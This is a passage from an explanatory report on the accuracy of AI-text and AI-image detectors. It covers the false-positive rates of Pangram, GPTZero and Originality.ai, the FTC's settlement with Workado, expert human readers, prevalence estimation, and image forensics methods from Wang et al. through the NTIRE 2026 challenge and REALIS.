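Detectors score text on different scales, so the table's figures are not directly comparable. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compare the detectors under a "policy cap", a limit on false positives that they recommend to institutions. They set each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and measure how much AI text the detector misses.

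With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed 0.1% to 0.4% of each generator's passages. Originality.ai missed 0.8% to 23%, and its false positive rate of 0.55% was slightly over the cap. GPTZero missed all the AI-generated passages.

GPTZero's apparent failure at the 0.5% cap comes from a handful of human passages. The cap allows about ten wrong flags among 1,992 human passages, but GPTZero wrongly flagged about 14 (0.71%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Too many of those 14 scored as high as any AI passage, so GPTZero could stay under the cap only at a threshold that flagged nothing. At a 1% cap, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages.

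GPTZero's 14 errors in 1,992 human passages are consistent with a true false-positive rate between about 0.4% and 1.2%, so it might have come in under the cap on a new sample. Pangram's advantage on human text is better supported. It flagged none of the passages at a threshold of 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but the sample is too small to test that cap, which would allow only 0.2 false positives in 1,992 passages.

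GPTZero objects that Jabarian and Imas read the wrong field of its output. Their appendix confirms that they used the average of the scores for individual sentences rather than the field that gives the probability for the whole document. In GPTZero's own re-run on the same passages, its detector flagged one human text as AI and missed 52 AI texts, while Pangram flagged one and missed 85.

GPTZero's re-run, in which its own product ranked first, changed the detector version as well as the field. It used a version from December 2025, four months after the study, while the Pangram results appear to date from the original data collection. The re-run therefore doesn't show how the version that Jabarian and Imas tested would have done with the right field.

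### Epoch AI's test on the models of 2026

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on a harder task, with text from newer generators. The human-written text consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. They came from 99 well-known authors, five passages from each, split equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

Epoch AI showed each author's five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each to write a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. It then gave the same model a plain prompt on that subject, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on format. GPT-5.5 tended to write too much, and cutting its passages to length left some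 ending mid-thought, so Epoch AI also removed the last sentences of other passages.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain prompt, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitation, missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitated blogs, missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitated fiction, missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
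| Imitated science, missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, which missed 24% to 29% of the AI imitations. Of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, Pangram missed 16 and GPTZero missed 12. A likely reason is that scientific prose is formulaic whoever writes it, so a detector that rarely flags human scientists has to let through a lot of formulaic prose, including good imitations.

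By the 3/n rule, no flags on 495 human passages means a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%, if the passages are independent. They are not quite independent because each writer contributed five. If a detector always gave all five the same verdict, there would be only 99 independent trials and the bound would be 3%. The writers were also established, and their work was freely available online, so some of the passages may have been in the detectors' training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the detectors would wrongly flag first-year students' work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) similarly reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark, which by the same rule allows a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. Both detectors caught every text that three recent models had generated.

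Nakajima and Mizuno found even more misses in scientific writing. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of their 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human. The rate varied strongly between versions of the language models. Epoch AI's scientific passages, generated with plain prompts, almost never passed as human. For the abstracts, however, the model was given the key points of a real paper, which is closer to how a scientist would use one.

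Pangram and GPTZero can also return the verdict "mixed" for a text that seems partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss, since none of its passages were mixed. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. It would add no false positives in this test, because neither detector labeled a human passage "mixed". But Isley and colleagues found that it did add false positives on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" also counted. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts both counted.

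### Advertised accuracy and the Workado case

Vendors usually advertise a single figure. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* lists several of these, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% on a mixed test set for GPTZero. Pangram caught all the AI text from Epoch AI's plain prompts, consistent with its advertised figure, but its recall was lower on the imitations (90%) and the rewritten abstracts (55% to 74%).

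In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, formerly Content at Scale, over claims about its AI detector. Workado advertised that the detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether text came from a person or from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard, and that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and did no training of its own. The students had trained the model only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took the 98.3% figure from their test on academic text. Workado's customers were mainly checking marketing copy and other plain prose.

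The students had also published results for non-academic text. The FTC's April 2025 announcement gives the model's accuracy on this text as 53% and quotes an official who called the product no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, however, 53.2% was the model's recall, the share of AI-generated texts that it caught, and its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text was 74.5%. If both figures come from one test set with equal numbers of each kind, the model flagged only about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The advertised figure was still far too high for the text that customers were submitting.

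The FTC voted 3–0 in August 2025 to give final approval to a settlement with Workado. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the order also covers image and video detectors and generally lasts 20 years. It binds only Workado, but any other company that advertises an accuracy figure measured on a different kind of text runs a similar legal risk.

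### Expert human readers

Some people are also very good at detecting AI-generated text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. The readers received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

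Four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged about 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing flagged about 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and 3% to 4% of the human ones. These five then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one, an article by o1-pro. It was right on every article that o1-pro had written and then disguised to sound human. Of these disguised articles, Binoculars caught at most 7%, GPTZero 47%, and Pangram 90% to 97%, depending on the version.

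The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where a model uses synonyms. The non-experts tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

The vote was much more reliable than the individual readers. One expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer and caught only 17% of o1-pro's plain articles and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch with Claude's. The vote's record therefore doesn't apply to a single experienced teacher judging a student's work. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2%. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article, whereas Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's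 price at about 2 cents for a news article.

Russell and colleagues also compiled the experts' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI articles but flagged 11% of the human ones, and it almost never caught the disguised articles. Language models have since become much better at this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) reports false-positive rates near zero for recent models on 9,687 human documents in English. One of them, OpenAI's Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for the latest version of Pangram.

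### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one text can still measure how much AI text a large collection contains. The imaginary detector from the first section, with its threshold at 1.25, flags 10.6% of human texts and 89.4% of AI texts. If 10% of a collection is AI-generated, just over half of its flags are wrong, and nobody should accuse a writer on that basis. In a collection of 100,000 texts, it would flag about 18.5%. The earlier correction formula, where q is the flagged share, f the false-positive rate and r recall, then gives

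AI share = (q − f) / (r − f) = (0.185 − 0.106) / (0.894 − 0.106) ≈ 10%.

Chance errors on single texts largely cancel out in such a large collection, and the 95% margin of sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate requires only the expected number of wrong flags, not knowledge of which ones are wrong.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when r equals f, because a test that flags both groups equally often gives no information about their sizes. It also depends on accurate error rates. If the imaginary detector's true false-positive rate were 11.6% and the analyst used 10.6%, the estimate would be about 11.1%, and testing more texts would not correct the error. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*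 (2026) takes f from scientific papers of 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detector catches every AI paper (r = 1), which reduces the formula to (q − f)/(1 − f). If the detector does miss some, the result is too low.

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a collection without classifying each text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) does this with maximum likelihood on reviews for AI conferences. With P and Q again as the distributions of human and AI text, a collection with an AI share of α follows the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The method estimates P and Q from reviews of known origin, then finds the α that makes the observed collection most probable. Visokay and colleagues still use detector scores, but treat each one as a noisy measurement of a page rather than as its label.

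In the largest application to journalism, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. The team included Emi and Spero of Pangram, so outside checks matter. On a balanced sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels and 78.4% of its AI labels.

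To check for false positives, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.10%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.23%. With that false positive rate and perfect recall, the formula lowers the estimated AI share from 9.1% to 9.0%. Missed AI articles would change the estimate more. If Pangram caught only 90% of them, the true share would be about 10%, and if it caught 70%, nearly 13%.

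The correction for false positives is larger where AI text is rare. Pangram flagged 0.71% of news articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. At a false-positive rate of 0.10%, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong, and at 0.23%, about one in three. Pangram flagged 4.56% of the same papers' opinion pieces, so false positives at these rates would not change the finding that AI text is more common in opinion than in news.

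The detector flagged 31% of non-English articles, compared with 8% of English ones. Machine translation of human-written articles might have caused the gap, so Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered the AI scores on average, which makes that explanation unlikely, though they tested only one translation model.

At a false-positive rate of 0.10%, about 170 of the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged would be false positives, so a flag does not prove that a particular article is AI-generated. Russell and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about individual journalists.

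In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) later ran Pangram on 310 guest columns that the same three papers published over a month in summer 2026. Pangram labelled ten as AI and another 40 as partly AI. One of the ten, by the provost of Dartmouth College, scored 100%. He replied that the essay came from his own thinking, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the Post had then edited it several times. The score does not show how much of the wording was his. Counting his column as human would lower the share labelled AI from 3.2% to 2.9%.

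## How image detectors work, from the 2020 classifier of Wang and colleagues onward

Most image detectors are neural networks that, like the text detector Pangram, learn from labelled examples. They rely on traces that generators leave in the pixels by accident, unlike watermarks, which are added on purpose. These traces are usually too faint for people to see. Different families of generators leave different traces, so the main difficulty is detecting images from an unseen generator, one whose output was not in the detector's training data.

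### A classifier trained on one generator

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others (*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, 2019, presented at a conference in 2020). Most leading generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two networks that are trained against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones.

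All the generated training images came from a GAN called ProGAN. For each of 20 subject categories, Wang and colleagues collected 18,000 ProGAN images and 18,000 real photographs, 720,000 images in total. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to tell the two kinds apart.

During training, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG, a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail. These changes kept the network from depending on details that occur only in untouched ProGAN images.

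The test covered 11 generators. The measure was average precision, which is the share of flags that are right, averaged over all levels of recall. Like AUC, it depends only on how the detector ranks the images. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% when half the images are generated. Some of the results were:

| Test images | Trained without blur or JPEG | Trained with both |
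|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 98.1% |
| SAN (sharpened photographs) | 93.6% | 63.9% |
| DeepFake (swapped faces) | 98.2% | 66.3% |

Blurring and compressing the training images improved detection for most generators but worsened it for SAN, probably because SAN's output differs from a real photograph only in the finest detail, which blurring removes. Detection also worsened on swapped faces, and Wang and colleagues found no clear reason for this. Training on more varied subjects also helped. Average precision over all 11 generators was 81% with two categories of subject and 91% with 16, but 20 categories brought no further gain.

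*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested the same classifier with a threshold chosen on ProGAN images. On GauGAN, its average precision was 98%, but it detected only 59% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the real ones.

### The traces that enlargement leaves

All 11 generators build an image by enlarging a small grid of numbers, usually in several steps. Enlargement can leave a regular pattern, which is easiest to see in one dimension.

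Take a row of four equal values: 1, 1, 1, 1. One way to double its length is to insert a zero after each value:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

A filter then fills the gaps by adding to each position a fraction w of both its neighbours. If w is 0.5, every zero becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the row is constant again. But a generator learns its filters from data, and they are rarely so exact. If w is 0.4, the gaps become 0.8:

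1, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8

The doubled row is a constant 0.9 plus a ripple that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum is the strength of each wave. The original row's spectrum had only a constant part, but doubling added a peak at the highest possible frequency, where the wave changes direction at every position.

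The same happens with any signal. Let s(m) be a smooth, stretched version of the original. Inserting zeros gives

y(m) = ½ s(m) + ½ (−1)ᵐ s(m).

At even positions the two halves add up to s(m), and at odd positions they cancel. The first half is the wanted signal, and the second is a copy with its sign flipped at every other position, which moves its low frequencies to the top of the spectrum. Any part of this copy that the filter fails to remove stays in the image as a ripple. The next doubling doubles the ripple's wavelength and adds a new ripple, so repeated doubling produces peaks at regular intervals in the spectrum. For a two-dimensional image, these peaks form a grid of dots.

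Wang and colleagues averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 images from each generator and found regular dots or lines for most generators. But ProGAN and BigGAN had relatively few, so a classifier trained on ProGAN must have used other traces too. It still ranked ProGAN's images perfectly after they were blurred, which suggests that the traces were not confined to high frequencies.

### Why diffusion models broke these detectors

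A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. When Ojha and colleagues ran the ProGAN-trained classifier on images from two diffusion models, it detected 3.1% and 4.7% of them. It detected 4.9% of images from an open version of DALL-E, which used a different method from either GANs or diffusion models. Although it labelled over 99% of the real photographs correctly, its overall accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing.

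The average spectra of the diffusion images lacked the grid that GANs leave and looked more like those of real photographs. Ojha and colleagues also plotted how the classifier represented the images internally. ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while the diffusion images were mixed in with the real ones. In training, the network had only needed to recognise ProGAN's traces, so "real" became what Ojha and colleagues call a sink class, a label for everything without those traces.

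Adding one diffusion model to the training data does not make a detector reliable on images from other generators. Diffusion models leave their own traces, which Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues note in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tend to be more specific to each model than those of GANs. A network that Ojha and colleagues trained only on images from a diffusion model also did poorly on GAN images, with an average precision of just 60%.

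### Features from a pretrained vision model

Ojha and colleagues proposed using a network that had not been trained to separate real images from generated ones. They chose CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, called features. The researchers left CLIP's weights unchanged and tried two simple classifiers on the features, again with only ProGAN's images as generated examples.

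The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the features of all the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. The linear classifier learns one weight for each feature, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. On images from diffusion models and DALL-E, both were about 82% to 84% accurate, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of the 2020 classifier.

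When Ojha and colleagues let training change CLIP's weights, accuracy on the same images fell to between 50% and 53%. The network had again specialised in ProGAN's traces. Keeping CLIP's weights fixed prevents this, because the classifier can only reweight the features CLIP already extracts.

Fixed features can lower accuracy when the training data are better. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, used a different vision model and a training set built to remove misleading differences between real and generated images. Training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 95.2%, against 68.5% with fixed features. They suggest that the last layer of such a model mostly describes what a picture shows and loses the fine detail that carries traces of generation.

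### DIRE and reconstruction error

DetectGPT uses a language model's own probabilities to detect generated text, and Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use a diffusion model in a similar way. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the diffusion model backwards to turn the image into noise.
2. Run it forwards from that noise to reconstruct the image.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the original and take the absolute value at every pixel.
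4. Give the resulting difference image to a classifier trained on such images.

With I for the backward run and R for the forward run, the difference image is

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|.

The hypothesis is that a diffusion model can closely reproduce images made by diffusion models, but not all the detail of a real photograph, so generated images should differ less from their reproductions. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a detector on images from one diffusion model and reported an average accuracy of 99.9% on images from eight diffusion models. The 2020 classifier scored 51.1% on the same images.

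*AEROBLADE* (2024) showed that the released DIRE classifiers were detecting a file format. The program had saved the difference images of real photographs as JPEGs and those of generated images as PNGs, which are lossless. When the generated ones were converted to JPEG, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the classifiers called almost everything real. A second experiment used 1,000 difference images, all from generated pictures. Half were saved as JPEGs and labelled "real", and three DIRE classifiers told the two halves apart with over 99% accuracy.

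The hypothesis may still be sound. *AEROBLADE* relies on a version of it and needs no training. Stable Diffusion and similar models denoise a compressed form of the image, and a component called an autoencoder converts between that form and pixels. The method passes an image through this autoencoder and measures how much the image changes. In tests on images from Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky, the autoencoder that changed an image least was almost always the one that had produced it.

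Reconstruction can be slow, with DIRE taking over two seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, according to *LaRE²* (2024). *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) adds that the results depend on which model does the reconstructing and may not carry over to images from unknown generators.

### Shortcuts: compression and size

DIRE's reliance on file formats is a case of shortcut learning. A network learns whatever separates the real and generated images in its training set, even if the difference has nothing to do with how the images were made. Test images from the same collection usually share that difference, so the detector scores well on them but worse on images from elsewhere. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 detectors, which did much worse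 on real-world images than in the laboratory, probably partly because of shortcuts.

Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, a benchmark that combines photographs from the ImageNet collection with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs. Detectors trained on GenImage labelled many more generated images as real after even light compression. The detectors may have learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph, but the compression might instead have destroyed traces of generation.

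They therefore tried the reverse, using real photographs of faces in PNG format. A detector trained on Midjourney's images correctly labelled 80.5% of them as real. That rose to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. A real photograph has no traces of generation for compression to destroy, so the detector must have learned to treat compression itself as a sign of a real image.

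Image size was another shortcut for detectors. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. ResNet-50 shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, and larger images lose more detail, so a detector can learn to recognise how much an image has shrunk. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were about as large as the generated images they had trained on.

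Grommelt and colleagues then built a training set in which real and generated images had the same compression and similar sizes. This cut the number of images from about 320,000 to 75,000, but ResNet-50's average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. Accuracy fell by about 7 points in some cases where the test images were the same size as the generated training images, which suggests the shortcut had inflated the earlier figures.

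Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, distinguish a shortcut from a lack of robustness. A detector lacks robustness if compression hides the traces and makes it less certain about all images. It has a bias if compression pushes real and generated images towards the same label. They measure this with the score shift, the score of the altered image minus the score of the original. To demonstrate it, they trained three detectors on the same pictures with different compression:

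| Training images | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both kinds | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

In the second row, compression makes everything look real to the detector, and in the third row it makes everything look generated. Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors for the effects of compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found bias in all six. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in one of them, AIDE, because compression pushed its scores towards "real" but raised its accuracy on one set of images.

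### Subject matter and caption pairing

A detector can also learn to sort images by what they show. If the real training images mostly show dogs and the generated ones mostly show castles, a network can separate most of them by recognising dogs. The 2025 survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* warns that this can turn a detector into an object classifier.

Caption pairing is the usual remedy. For each real photograph, a program takes an existing caption or has a model write one, such as "a brown dog running on a beach". An image generator then makes a picture from that caption, and both images go into the training set. Dogs on beaches then appear equally often among the real and generated images, so a detector can't use them to tell the two apart. Emi and Spero's synthetic mirrors do the same for text. The paired images must also have the same file format, compression and size, which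 captions do not affect.

A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, including the lighting, the camera angle and the exact position of the dog. A network can still learn such differences. Guillaro and colleagues compared caption pairing with closer matches, using the same type of network each time and testing on ten sets of images. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on generated images:

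| How the generated training images were made | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From a caption of the real image | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| By passing the real image through an autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| By regenerating the real image with Stable Diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| By regenerating it, with extra versions in which objects were replaced | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The first three have almost the same AUC, so caption pairing ranked the images nearly as well as the closer matches did. Its accuracy was low mostly because the threshold of 0.5 did not suit the new images. The best result also needed other changes, including added noise and rescaling, so close matching accounts for only part of the gain.

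Other researchers change the training procedure instead of the images. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) adds a second network that tries to identify the subject and the generator from the detector's features, and trains the detector to prevent it from succeeding. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) also aims to block shortcuts based on subject matter. Trained only on ProGAN, its detector averaged 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark of Ojha and colleagues, but that benchmark's generators date from 2022 or earlier.

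### Training on thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, took a more direct approach to unseen generators by collecting images from as many generators as they could. Their set has 2.7 million images from 4,803 models. They automatically downloaded 4,763 of these models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and included about 400 images from each. These are all diffusion models, and many are variants of Stable Diffusion. The other 40 models include GANs and commercial products such as Midjourney.

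Park and Owens measured the effect of variety by training detectors on images from between 3 and 3,333 diffusion models, while keeping the number of generated images at 100,000. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 models and then levelled off. It improved even on images from GANs, though the training sets contained none. Evidently, even variants of one model differ enough, for instance in how they process images, that training on many of them keeps a network from relying on features specific to a few.

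Training on more types of generator also helped. A detector trained on 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked models of many types did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on 1.9 million images from the 4,763 diffusion models, and combining the two sets worked better still. Like Guillaro and colleagues, Park and Owens got better results from training the whole network than from keeping its features fixed.

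Park and Owens, however, found that detectors did about equally well whether the real photographs were the ones whose captions had been used to generate the fake images or came from other collections. They conclude that close matching may matter less when the training set is large enough. Their collections of photographs were also broad, so even the mismatched sets probably had many subjects in common. The finding would not carry over to a detector trained on real and generated images of different subjects, such as dogs in one set and castles in the other.

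Park and Owens's best detector was 89.2% accurate on 21 generators that were not in the training set, compared with 54.0% for the CLIP-based classifier of Ojha and colleagues and 51.3% for the 2020 classifier. They still consider its error rates too high for many critical uses, and they advise against using detectors trained on their data to judge images in practice. Ren, Zhou and colleagues compared 23 detector versions in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) and ranked Park and Owens's detector first, with a mean accuracy of 75.0%.

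## Image detectors tested on the generators of 2026

In tests published in 2026, free downloadable image detectors missed most images from recent generators, while the best entries in a competition scored generated images above real ones almost every time. Much of the difference comes from the data each detector was trained on.

### Detectors used as released

Ren and colleagues, whose comparison ranked Park and Owens's detector first, ran all 23 detector versions on 12 test collections, which included images from 291 generators. They didn't retrain the detectors, and they kept every threshold at 0.5. Most people who use a free detector also don't retrain it or adjust its threshold.

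Mean accuracy ranged from 75.0% for the winner to 37.5% for a version of the 2020 classifier by Wang and colleagues. Some of the collections apparently contain almost nothing but generated images, although Ren and colleagues describe their test sets as balanced. One detector scored 0.2% on one collection, but on a balanced set it would have scored 50% just by calling every image real. Accuracy on a collection of almost all generated images is close to recall, so the means mix two measures, and a mean below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

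The results for single generators are easier to interpret, because they give the share of each generator's images that the detectors caught on average:

| Generator | Images caught |
|---|---|
| ProGAN | 87% |
| StyleGAN2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 73% |
| DALL-E 3 | 31% |
| Midjourney v7 | 24% |
| Flux Dev | 21% |
| Imagen 4 | 19% |
| Firefly v4 | 18% |

These averages include old detectors that were never likely to do well, and a few detectors still caught nearly all the images from many recent generators. But even Park and Owens's detector scored only 35% to 42% on images from the newest commercial generators.

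Choosing a detector by its score on one benchmark is also risky, because detectors can rank differently on another. Ren and colleagues compared the detectors' rankings on each pair of image collections using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. A detector called SAFE scored 99.8% on GenImage but 3.2% on the test images from Park and Owens's collection.

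Training data explained much of this. On one collection of images from more than 40 generators, the version of the AIDE detector trained on GenImage scored about 54%, while the version with the same design trained on ProGAN scored under 5%. Ren and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, whose makers can retrain them when a new generator appears.

### The NTIRE competition

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held with CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The dataset covered 42 generators. The organisers supplied a training set from 20 open generators and kept most of the strongest generators, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5, for validation and testing. To keep detectors from relying on shortcuts, they used caption pairing and gave real and AI-generated images similar sizes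 and compression.

They also put half of the test images through one to five random distortions, such as blur, noise, cropping and repeated compression. They used 36 types in all, some of which were not in the training program. Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table gives the AUCs of five of the top nine, averaged over two test sets of 2,500 images each:

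| Place | Team | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.972 can still make many errors. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, like those of the imaginary detector in the first section, it would have a recall of about 65% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With an AUC of 0.997, the recall would be about 95%. The competition did not measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

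The two leading teams both started from DINOv3, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, and adjusted all its weights. MICV combined six DINOv3 networks and trained them on millions of images from public collections, open generators such as Qwen-Image, and commercial generators such as GPT-Image, Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. Ant International combined two networks of 7 billion parameters each and trained them on about a million images. Ant International's results kept improving with larger networks and higher resolutions.

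Both teams also distorted their training images much more heavily than Wang and colleagues, who had used blur and JPEG compression, by applying several changes in sequence to a single image. Shallow Real, which came ninth, also used DINOv3 and trained with the organisers' distortions. It did almost as well as the winners on undistorted images, but its performance dropped far more on distorted ones. The teams' methods differed in too many ways to tell which part explains the difference in results.

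The competition is weaker evidence about how detectors handle unseen generators than its design suggests. MICV had trained on images from Nano Banana Pro, which was in one of the test sets, and from other models in the same families as test generators. However, Ant International did equally well, and it lists no commercial generators among those it used to make extra training images.

### REALIS and its matched images

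Many of the same researchers later built a harder test, *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1.43 million real and generated images, again using 42 generators. They had a language model turn a description of each real image into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words, and gave each prompt to three or four generators. They then applied the same limits on brightness, complexity and quality to real and generated images.

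Prompts alone do not make the two kinds of image equally common in every style and subject. For the hardest part of the dataset, called Expert, the researchers therefore added a matching procedure:

1. Summarise each image in 12 numbers, based on its subject, the objects in it, the type of picture and measures of its quality.
2. Estimate how densely real and generated images cluster around that point, from the distances to the nearest images of each kind.
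3. Keep the image only if the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The procedure keeps an image only if, among images similar to it, neither real nor generated ones are more than about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as common as the other. If generated pictures of castles at sunset were five times as common as real ones, the procedure would discard them. Subject and general appearance are therefore of little use for telling whether a remaining image is real or generated. Traces in the pixels can still help, because the 12 numbers mostly don't capture them.

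The matching mattered less than the choice of generators, lowering the average AUC of released detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the set to the strongest generators lowered the average to 0.723, and requiring high picture quality lowered it to 0.716. Expert contains about 130,000 images, and the generated ones come from 16 models.

The researchers also made a processed version of Expert with chains of up to five transformations, often followed by shrinking. They tested detectors as released and again after training them on REALIS. The table gives AUCs for four of them on the part of Expert that comes from seven open generators:

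| Detector | Unprocessed, as released | Unprocessed, after training | Processed, as released | Processed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based classifier of Ojha and colleagues | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |
| DIRE | 0.479 | 0.869 | 0.487 | 0.657 |
| RINE | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| SPAI | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |

On the processed images, the best conventional detector as released had an AUC of 0.550, and the best after training, the classifier of Ojha and colleagues, had 0.752. Under the bell-curve assumption, these AUCs would mean recalls of about 2% and 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. RINE's high AUC on GenImage, 0.973, did not carry over to these images.

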